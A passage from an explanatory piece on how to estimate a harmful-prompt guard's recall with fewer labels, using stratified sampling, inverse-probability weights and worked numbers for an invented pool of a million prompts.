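or 2.5 points. If 0.5% of traffic is harmful, finding 200 such prompts at random takes about 40,000 labels. Even then, the developer couldn't reliably distinguish a guard that catches 85% from one that catches 82%. If the two guards disagreed in correctness on 10% of the harmful prompts, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 points.

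Stratified sampling can reduce the amount of labeling needed. The developer divides the pool into groups, labels a larger share of the prompts in groups likely to contain harm, and weights each result by the inverse of its selection probability. A model's scores can define the groups without biasing the test, as long as every prompt has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

In an invented pool of a million prompts, 5,000 are harmful. The 50,000 prompts that an existing guard scores highest include 4,900 of the harmful ones, and the other 950,000 include 100. The developer labels 4,500 prompts from the high-scoring group and 6,500 from the rest, then counts each labelled prompt from the first group as about 11 prompts and each from the second as about 146. If the new guard catches 86.5% of the harmful prompts in the high-scoring group and 10% of those in the rest, its overall recall is 85%.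 The standard error is again about 2.5 points, but the test needs 11,000 labels instead of 40,000.

The saving shrinks quickly if the existing guard confidently misses many attacks. Suppose the high-scoring group contains only 4,000 of the 5,000 harmful prompts, and the new guard catches 95% of those and 45% of the other 1,000. The same precision then takes about 33,000 labels, even with the best split between the two groups. The developer can reduce this number by adding prompts flagged by other sources, such as users or a different company's guard, to the high-scoring group.

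Even 11,000 test labels are more than twice the 5,000 in the training set. The labeling cost is easier to justify if the company uses the test set for several decisions, such as setting the guard's threshold or comparing suppliers. The company would also need to add recent traffic to the test set before each new comparison.
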